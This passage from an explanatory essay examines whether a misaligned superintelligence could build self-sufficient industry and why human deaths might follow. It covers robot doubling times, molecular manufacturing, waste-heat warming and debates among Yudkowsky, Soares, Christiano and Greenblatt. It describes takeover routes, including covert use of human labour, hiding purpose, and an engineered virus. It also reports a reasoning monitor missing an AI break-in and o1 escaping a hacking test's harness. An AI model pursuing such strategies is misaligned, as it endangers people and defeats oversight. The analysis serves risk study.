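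Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the break-ins, but another monitor, which checks models' written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that established security practices still decide the outcome of such incidents. McKerchar's employer, Sophos, sells that kind of protection, but Anthropic also believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented its four break-ins.

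An AI that got past these defences would still depend on the people it was trying to defeat for as long as it used their labour, computers and electricity. Hired helpers can quit or go to the police, owners can clean their hijacked computers, and people supply the power that data centres run on. Yudkowsky, Soares and Karnofsky therefore see familiar channels mainly as a way for an AI to get started. It would use them to obtain money, computers, helpers and a safe place to build, and would then start replacing human industry with its own.

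## Could AI build and run its own industry?

AI could not build and run its own industry today, because people still supply its electricity and chips and do nearly every repair. Soares's scenario assumes that it eventually could. That premise, more than any other, separates the scenario from self-driving cars, armed drones and botnets, which all stop working soon after people stop maintaining them.

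Self-copying machinery is clearly possible, since living cells copy themselves. Critics doubt that industry could copy itself quickly, that AI could master all the work involved, or that people would let this happen.

### What AI needs to keep running

| What AI needs | Who supplies it today | How soon a shortage would matter (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Technicians who maintain pumps and chillers, and water companies | Minutes |
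| Electricity | Power-station and grid crews, and the people who mine coal and drill for gas | Days, once backup generators run out of diesel |
| Transport | Lorry drivers, ship crews and dock workers | Weeks |
| Spare parts and repairs | Data-centre technicians and equipment makers | Months |
| Metals and chemicals | Mines, refineries and chemical plants in dozens of countries | Months or years |
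| New chips | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands and memory from South Korea | Years |

Chips are the last thing an AI would need to make for itself, because they wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faulty chips or chip memory caused roughly 200 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If every such fault had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 8% a year. At that rate, a data centre with power but no replacement chips would still have about half its chips working after eight years, provided somebody maintained the rest of the equipment. An AI that could run power stations might therefore survive for years before it had to make its own chips.

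AI would need capable robots to build and run its own industry. In 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Self-driving vehicles have improved since then, but people still do nearly all such repairs.

### Starting with human industry

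Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to start with the computers and industrial machines that people have already built, as they explain in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, another page of their book's supplement. The AI would use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA-synthesis laboratories to develop its own biotechnology. Each generation of equipment would help to make the next, until it was completely self-sufficient.

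They do not expect a shortage of minds to delay AI in building its own industry, and estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were already running at any one time in August 2025. They also note that people began naked on the savannah and still built a technological civilisation. A superintelligence would be cleverer and have all of human industry to start from.

The savannah is a weak precedent for speed, because people took tens of thousands of years. A comment under Lee's article argues that Europeans conquered the Americas partly because they brought guns, which would have taken them decades to make without modern tools. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the value of a head start, but it also shows how much their sequence depends on one. The AI would have to keep human industry running, with its owners' consent or without their noticing, until the replacement was ready.

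### The arithmetic of doubling

If robots can build robots, and the factories and power stations that robots need, their number can grow exponentially. Suppose there are N₀ robots to begin with and the stock doubles every T years. After t years there are

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

robots. The doubling time T makes an enormous difference. Starting from one million robots:

| Doubling time | Robots after ten years | Time to reach a billion |
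|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 trillion | 5 years |
| 1 year | 1 billion | 10 years |
| 2 years | 32 million | 20 years |
| 5 years | 4 million | 50 years |

The starting number of robots matters much less. Beginning with 16,000 robots instead of a million would add only six doublings, or six years if the doubling time T is one year.

T has to cover everything the robots depend on. If the number of robots could double every six months but the electricity supply took four years to double, the robots would soon sit idle for lack of power. The formula also assumes that T is constant, but it could fall as designs improved or rise as the best sites and ores ran out.

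### Why some researchers expect T to be about a year

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three stages in which AI could expand industry. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories double about once a year using existing physical technology. Finally, microscopic machines might double in days or weeks. The last estimate is based on comparisons with living things and on experience curves, which show how production costs fall as manufacturers make more of a product.

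Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, has made a more detailed estimate of the second stage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do, at a competitive cost, and asks how fast an economy could then grow without any new technology. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence.)

A simplified version of the calculation has only one industry, which makes machines. Suppose each year the machines produce new machines worth a fraction a of the existing stock, after paying for materials, and a fraction d of the stock wears out. If all the new machines are used to make more machines, the stock grows at a rate g = a − d, and its doubling time is 0.69/g years.

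*AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates the fastest rate at which about 400 industries could expand together if they reinvested everything, using a method developed by John von Neumann. The data come from US government tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft, and from tables of each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder's estimate is 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, which is a doubling time of about 15 months. If machines run around the clock, the rate rises to 0.79 and the doubling time falls to 11 months.

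Today's economy grows far more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories next year would have no one to staff the new ones, so it makes sense for countries to consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would do about $263,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would still double in just over two years.

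He finds that raw materials would slow growth only a little. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even if extracting copper took two or three times as much equipment, it would not matter much. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

### Waiting for factories

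Construction time has a bigger effect when growth is fast. Suppose new machines start work only after a delay of L years. The growth rate must then satisfy

g = a × e^(−gL),

ignoring wear. If a is 1 and there is no delay, the stock doubles in about 8 months. A six-month delay raises that to 12 months, and a two-year delay to 19 or 20. Making the machines twice as productive would help surprisingly little with a two-year delay, cutting the doubling time only to about 14 months. This is the same limit that physical work sets on the value of fast thinking.

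Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Binder thinks robots working day and night could put up a structure in three to six months. Even with plausible delays, his estimate for the whole economy is still about a year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that savings requiring no inventions could cut T to between four and eight months. Some come from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices and payroll systems. Others come from returning to older methods. A steel mill in 1947, for example, used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots made labour almost free. Concrete would still need time to harden, and chip factories would still need time to raise the share of chips that work.

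Energy also limits how fast an industry can grow, as Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it. The number of such panels could not double in less than about a week, however clever their designers were. Real panels take roughly a year to produce the energy used to make them, so an economy that ran only on them could not double faster than about every eight months.

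All these estimates are for an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for that. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder works out the fastest way to convert it without lowering anyone's standard of living. If half of output is reinvested and new equipment takes six months to come into use, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. In a faster case, with machines running around the clock and no construction delays, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

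So even if full automation arrived tomorrow, Binder's model implies that the old economy would still make up most of the economy for several years. That is much slower than Soares's point about AI thinking 10,000 times faster might suggest, but very fast compared with how long governments usually take to reach agreements.

The calculation shows what automated industry could do if AI and robots could already do every job, but it gives no reason to expect them to reach that point. A forum post sharing Forethought's podcast interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) similarly objects that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

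### Robots in 2026

The world already makes a great many robots, but few of them could help to build a factory. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated production in 2025 for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
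| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids starts from a very small base. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or publicity. Robotic arms already do serious factory work, but their production is growing slowly. People also run the factories and supply the parts, so none of these doubling times is the T of a self-copying industry.

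Robots are getting more capable. Binder reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating the machines by remote control. He argues that control has long been the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, and people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. An AI that could do every remote job could also operate these machines. The argument is persuasive for work that people already do by remote control, but much less so for tasks like reaching behind a pipe to feel whether a bolt is loose, because few machines have a good sense of touch.

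Denain and Rivière also looked at what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough for everyone to want one. The scarcest parts would be precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire output of reducers, they could make about 500,000 robots a year. New reducer factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

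These estimates leave out robots building robots and assume that ordinary managers and workers run everything. The historical examples suggest that a determined government could go faster for a while. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. But the government achieved this by converting car factories to aircraft production and diverting workers and metal from other uses. An industry that also has to double all its own suppliers can't keep taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy for long.

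### Drexler's molecular factories

Smaller machines could copy themselves much faster. A reader of Binder's series who had made a rougher estimate of the doubling time reduced it to about five weeks, mainly by assuming factory machinery a fifth of its normal size. A shorter arm moves a shorter distance, so it finishes each task sooner. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't benefit in the same way.

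Eric Drexler, an American engineer, took this idea to its limit. An arm that is a million times shorter can make a million times as many movements a second if its tip moves at the same speed. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed factories with moving parts the size of molecules. Conveyors would carry reactive molecules to positioning devices, which would press each one against the right spot on a growing object until a chemical bond formed. Larger devices would join the pieces into bigger ones. Drexler's main example was a desktop machine that weighed about a kilogram and could make a kilogram of product in an hour. The products could include more factories, so T might be a matter of hours.

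Yudkowsky has pointed to this book when asked how an AI could stop relying on human labour, since people would have to build only the first factory.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, believed that molecular assemblers could not work. He had two well-known objections to machines that handle single atoms. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and controlling them all would take more "fingers" than could fit into the space, because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might not come off the finger holding it. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men.

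Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. It would hold a whole molecule and move it into place, and the bonds between the molecule's atoms would keep them together. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, make precise molecules without fingers.

Smalley took up the comparison, writing that enzymes work in water and that nothing in biology makes a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler's machines needed water, he argued, they could not make most of modern technology. If they did not, Drexler would have to explain an area of chemistry that scientists had missed for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that controlling the position of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong ones apart. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said that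 "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

Neither of them had an experiment that could settle this, but a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has now produced some evidence. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can sense single atoms, to press a specially designed molecule against a chosen spot on a silicon surface. When they pulled the molecule away, it left a pair of carbon atoms behind. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They could also add a second pair on top of the first, and they made an X out of nine pairs.

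The result depended on covering the silicon with hydrogen and clearing only the spots where the researchers wanted carbon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, carbon transferred in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the researchers could seldom plan more than about five steps ahead. They then changed the molecule's legs and a single atom in its core to make a tool that removes silicon atoms instead. This tool worked in all 163 attempts.

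These experiments are evidence against Smalley's strongest claim. A computer-guided machine can make the intended reaction happen most of the time in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. But the list of reactions is still very short, and the machine is far from being able to copy itself. The carbon experiments took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each tool molecule delivers one pair of atoms, and then the researchers have to move to a fresh one. Chemists made these molecules beforehand by ordinary methods. The microscope used for this work is billions of times larger than what it builds.

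The chance of an error also grows with each step. With a 93% success rate per step, nine steps in a row all go right about half the time, and a hundred do so about once in a thousand attempts. A device with a million parts would need far greater reliability, or a way to find and repair mistakes. Blue and colleagues removed some stray atoms as a first form of error correction. Drexler predicted reactions as reliable as the switches in a computer, at a million or more a second, but nobody has come close to that reliability or speed.

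### Living cells as proof

People who expect fast self-copying machines often start with cells as proof that such machines can exist. Some bacteria divide about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and each contains thousands of ribosomes that build proteins from stored instructions. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without any worldwide supply chain, and suggests that engineered organisms might one day be combined into large biological robots that could build ordinary mines and factories.

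This is stronger evidence than any drawing of a nanofactory. Cells run on common materials at ordinary temperatures, repair themselves and tolerate mistakes. They also show how exponential growth ends. If a single bacterium kept doubling every 20 minutes, its descendants would weigh thousands of times as much as the Earth after two days, but bacteria soon run out of food or poison themselves with waste.

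Cells are much weaker evidence for an industry that could support AI. A bacterium makes more bacteria, and Smalley was right that no known bacterium makes chips or power cables. But his conclusion that biology is limited to wood, flesh and bone leaves out the brain, the most relevant example. A human brain thinks using about 20 watts, and it grows from food. If an AI could design living tissue that ran the AI's software, it might not need silicon. No one knows how to do this, and testing designs in living tissue takes time, so only a superintelligence could make it practical.

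Engineered biology could also help an AI without making it self-sufficient. Microbes already produce medicines and fuels, and could produce other materials an AI could use. These processes still need tanks, pumps, sugar and people to look after them.

### Millions of jobs, some of them unwritten

Modern industry involves millions of specialised tasks. One of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines contains more than 100,000 parts, and a chip factory also needs extremely pure chemicals and hundreds of other tools. If industry has a million tasks and AI masters 99.9% of them, a thousand are left, and failing at just one of them could stop production.

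Binder replies that a few leftover jobs would not hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. He thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

That may be right about growth, but it does not help an AI become independent. An economy that was 95% automated could be growing very fast and still stop if the people doing the last 5% stopped working. The workers with the rarest skills would have more power over AI than ever. So an industrial explosion could begin well before AI stopped needing people, and the danger Soares describes would come only when AI could do the last few jobs.

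Chips are probably the hardest case. A commenter on Binder's first article suggested that doubling advanced chip production every year would be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could build extra capacity to make up for long delays. But he had not studied chip production in detail, and he accepted that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables. This is a real weakness in his method, because the tables record how much an industry spends on machinery, and money can't immediately replace a machine that only one company knows how to make.

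Much of that knowledge has never been written down. Experienced technicians know how a machine sounds before it fails, or which adjustment to try first. TSMC had the designs and the money for its chip factory in Arizona, but it delayed the start of production by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

AI would have some advantages in learning these skills. It could pay experts to explain their work, study recordings from thousands of factories, and try things for itself. Once one copy had learned a skill, every other copy could have it, whereas TSMC has to train people one at a time. AI might also avoid the hardest tasks by choosing simpler designs. Binder notes that factory work requires nimble fingers partly because people designed factories for workers with hands. But practice with real machines takes time and produces scrap, and an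 AI hiding its purpose would have to practise without arousing suspicion.

### The power to refuse

Lee's main objection is that physical power matters more than intelligence. A rogue AI would begin without workers, infrastructure or natural resources, and intelligence would not automatically provide them. In the discussion under his article, he applied this to Karnofsky's scenario of AIs arming themselves from a secure base. Even if the AIs had a trillion dollars and could do the work of a million people, he argued, they would need a permit for any large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. They would also have to recruit skilled workers, who would realise what they were making, and some would report it.

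To hide on a deserted Pacific island, the AIs would first have to build a port and an airport, and the American government would notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world might make many light weapons, but Lee doubts they could produce the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. He concludes that anyone other than a government who tried this would be caught long before becoming a threat to the world.

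The objection is convincing if an AI would have to build an army in secret, but weaker if people want its factories. Nobody would need to hide a plant that made household robots, solar panels or chips, and governments might support it with tax breaks. If companies let AI run these plants because it was cheaper, AI could end up with most of an independent industry before it did anything hostile.

Other readers argued that people already take orders from software. One imagined an AI that caused traffic jams through Google Maps, or sent out toy drones from an Amazon warehouse, where the staff pack whatever the computer tells them to. Lee replied that he had trouble seeing how the AI would get from there to taking over the world. Such an AI would still need the warehouse staff.

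Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure, which he thinks is more sensible than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. MIRI would say that a superintelligence could get round such a rule. Binder sees a more ordinary problem, which is that places that followed the rule would fall behind economically. If one American state banned automated factories, companies would build them in the next state. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If production doubled every year, a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. Binder expects that at least one government would allow automated factories.

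Governments sometimes give up useful technology or control it tightly. One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another preferred to allow repair robots only under an on-site operator, who might control ten at a time. The first reader objected that inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot was secretly taking orders over the internet, but could see whether it had capable hands. Either rule would have to apply nearly everywhere and would sacrifice much of the cheap labour that makes robots attractive.

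## Why would people die if no one set out to kill them?

An AI that ran its own industry could do without people, but that alone would not kill anyone. People could do without most wild animals, and many of them survive. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives three reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people would still kill them. Its industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. It could take the matter and energy that people use. Or it could get rid of people because they might interfere with it or build a rival AI.

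Yudkowsky gave similar reasons on the podcast Hard Fork in September 2025. ForkLog reported him as saying that something very powerful and indifferent generally destroys people either on purpose or as a side effect. Of these reasons, only getting rid of possible rivals resembles an attack. In the other two cases, the AI would be pursuing some other goal, and people would die because it made no effort to keep them alive.

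### Ants under a building site

Soares, like the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares people to ants killed by construction work. The builders of a skyscraper don't hate the ants beneath it, but nobody changes the plan to save them. When Hagens asked on The Great Simplification whether even people in the Amazon or near the North Pole would die, Soares said they would.

The comparison with ants killed by construction explains how killing can happen without a motive, but not how it could lead to extinction. Building a skyscraper kills the colony underneath but not those in the next field, and perhaps 20 quadrillion ants are alive today. To kill even people in the Amazon, an AI's construction would have to cover most of the planet or change conditions everywhere.

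The argument depends partly on Soares's claim that most large changes to the planet would be deadly. People overheat and die within hours when the air is so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools them. They lose consciousness if oxygen in the air falls below half its present share. Machines tolerate a much wider range of conditions, and many would last longer without oxygen, which rusts steel. Living things have changed the whole planet by accident before. More than two billion years ago, microbes began filling the air with oxygen, a waste product of photosynthesis that was probably poisonous to many other organisms of the time.

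Whether "most" changes would be deadly depends on how one counts them, and an AI would not choose among them at random. But Soares needs only the weaker claim that an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop expanding its industry at the point where people started to die. For heat, that point can be estimated.

### The waste-heat calculation

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to get rid of. If the Earth absorbs P watts of sunlight and industry adds W watts of heat, its temperature goes from T to

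T × (1 + W/P)^(1/4).

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates to space like an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), although the greenhouse effect keeps the ground warmer. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which directly warms the planet by only about a hundredth of a degree. Present-day global warming comes mainly from carbon dioxide, which traps heat. If waste heat grew to 10% of absorbed sunlight, that 255 kelvin temperature would rise by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), or 1.024, which is about 6 °C.

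Ten per cent of absorbed sunlight is 600 times today's energy use, which takes just over nine doublings.

| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3 °C |
| 7 | 2% | 1.3 °C |
| 9 | 9% | 5 °C |
| 10 | 17% | 10 °C |
| 12 | 68% | 35 °C |

If energy use grew by 2% a year, nine doublings would take more than three centuries. If it doubled every year, as some researchers expect of automated industry, nine doublings would take nine years. A 6 °C rise would ruin harvests and make parts of the tropics dangerous to work in, but people could still live in cooler places. Three more doublings would make most of the world unliveable without artificial cooling. So with yearly doublings, a disaster that many people could survive would become one that hardly anyone could survive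 within a few years.

According to the press report *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky gave an example on Hard Fork of how people could die without anyone intending it. He said that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

The calculation leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Feedbacks like these probably more than double the warming from carbon dioxide, and they would add to this warming too. The oceans would delay the warming, because their surface takes years to warm and their depths take centuries. A fast-growing industry could therefore complete its tenth doubling before people felt the full effect of the first nine.

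The calculation also assumes that the energy is new to the Earth, as it would be from fusion, nuclear fission or sunlight beamed down from orbit. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, so an AI that relied on them would heat the planet much less. But to supply 600 times today's energy, panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover more than twice the world's land area, so the AI would want to cover farmland with them.

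An AI might also cool the planet, since its machines would work better in the cold. Reflecting a tenth of the sunlight back into space would cancel the 6 °C rise. If the AI blocked all the sunlight, it could release 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of its own heat without warming the Earth, but that would be deadly too, because every plant would die.

The assumption most open to doubt is that industry stays on Earth. Factories in space would not heat the planet, and they would have far more sunlight. The first factories would almost certainly be on the ground, close to existing mines and power stations. But if an AI put later ones in orbit after seven or eight doublings, the Earth would be warmer but still habitable.

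### Matter and energy

Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI does not hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak motive, because all the human bodies in the world contain only about as much energy as people now use in two or three days. The land, water and sunlight that keep people alive would be far more useful to an AI.

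Soares argues that an AI might burn the whole living world for energy. He recalls, without having checked recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it, which is roughly right for land plants. He adds that an AI could burn forests and collect sunlight too, so the forests would be worth burning if they yielded more energy than it took to harvest them. The AI would gain only about a week's worth of sunlight, and only once, but that small head start might matter if it wanted to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

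People don't kill everything they could use. They keep cows, for example, but Soares argues that this is because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply once there were cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because some people are fond of them. In a *Transcript* of a 2023 question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says that people are cleverer than chickens but not yet better designers than the evolution that produced chickens. A superintelligence might be a better designer, and would then have less reason to keep what evolution had made.

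### Getting rid of rivals

People who had built one superintelligence could build another. Soares accepts that people alone might not threaten the first one, but a second superintelligence could. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch for every attempt to build a competitor while clever people tried to evade its monitoring.

A reader of his essay replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. If so, this motive weakens as the AI gets stronger. It is most convincing for a system only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole, which would still face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs.

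A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks that by far the most plausible way for everyone, or nearly everyone, to die is for an AI to release an engineered virus as soon as there are enough robots to maintain its infrastructure, because everything it did afterwards would be easier. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post and works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is less sure. He argues that an AI steadily gaining power might lose by provoking people, and that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule and foreign customers to trade with, whereas an AI with its own industry would need neither.

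### Why not leave the Earth its sunlight?

Some people who want AI developed as fast as possible argue that the solar system is big enough for everyone. A superintelligence that wanted energy could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and leave a gap for the Earth. The gap would be tiny. The Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc of area πr² out of a sphere of area 4πd², where d is its distance from the Sun. Its share of the sunlight is therefore

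πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* (2024), replies that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so took a tiny share of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of his fortune is $77, which he could spend on something he wanted, but he will not send $77 to everyone who asks. Whether he spends the money depends on whether he wants to, and we can infer very little about that from his wealth.

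An AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but an AI that cared about people could still spare the energy. The argument that an AI would spare people because the solar system is large works only if the AI already has some reason to want them alive.

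People might offer to trade for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the imaginary countries of Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania needs only 45.

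Ricardo's argument that two countries can both gain from trade assumes that both go on existing. It compares trading only with not trading, so it doesn't rule out that one country would gain even more by taking the other's land. European settlers could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but often gained more by taking their land. A superintelligence could probably make more of what it wanted by using the Earth's sunlight itself than it could get by trading with people.

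All this assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to produce one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, it would consider that a failure and build another. As an example of persistence, he also cites a hacking test in which the computer that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. o1 found a way into the system running the test, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. The 2026 break-ins are more serious examples.

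An AI could work stubbornly at a task without wanting all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky links the two by arguing that training leaves an AI with many desires, and that at least one of them could probably always be satisfied a little better with more energy.

### Would caring slightly be enough?

In reply to Soares's essay, Christiano suggested that an AI's jumble of desires might also include slight concern for people. He guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources, so even a faint preference for people's survival, or for their deaths, would outweigh that gain.

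The main drawback of sparing people, for an AI, would be a delay to its expansion. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light years away. Leaving a year later would shorten that distance by about one light year, putting roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume out of range. Leaving a month later would put about one part in 60 billion out of range.

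People regularly pay more than a trillionth of humanity's income, about $100 a year, for things they care about only slightly. Christiano notes that most societies would give more than that to protect nature, or to respect gods they strongly doubt exist. He does not think anyone understands AI minds well enough to be confident that AIs would have no such preferences.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an AI's preferences to be messy, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. One point in Yudkowsky's favour is that energy is useful for almost any desire, while concern for people has to be a separate desire. Christiano's view is supported by the fact that AI learns from human writing and spends its training dealing with people, so it is likely to have preferences about them.

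In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. People who love nature might still redesign it, for example by getting rid of mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that liked having people around might redesign them too. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples are good reasons to doubt that people would flourish under such an AI, but weaker reasons to think everyone would die, since people survive in several of them.

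Another objection is that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents would fill the whole pantry with peaches rather than give 1% of it to apples. Similarly, an AI that had to give up one galaxy out of billions to save the Earth might prefer to keep the galaxy, however small a share of its resources that was. Greenblatt agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would reason this way, but he was thinking of a different attitude, which he finds quite natural. Even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

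An AI might also spare people as part of a trade with someone more powerful than they are. It might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humanity alive. Christiano also suggests that a civilisation which had kept control of its AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward those that treated people kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people, since doing so would take very few of its resources. Soares finds most of these ideas implausible, though he accepts that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens. Another reader described relying on helpful aliens as something people do after they run out of hope.

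The open letter *epistle to the successor* instead appeals to the self-interest of a future superintelligence. It argues that an AI which expects to learn much more should keep its options open, and that preserving the living world may take fewer resources than destroying it and bringing it back later. This would persuade only an AI that thought it might want the living world again, and even that AI might be satisfied with detailed records and a few frozen samples.

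### Would every person die?

Greenblatt estimated how likely these outcomes are in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. If humanity avoided extinction, he guesses that about 35% of people would die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent.

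Greenblatt attributes more than half of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion, and 4 or 5 points each to the takeover itself and to AIs that actively want people dead or changed. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. That gives about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and saves people. A small motive might not be enough if the AIs were in a hurry, if they were racing one another and could not agree to slow down, or if they never got round to protecting people.

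The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AIs would care at least a little, which is a guess. One reader of the post put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from about 70% to 12%.

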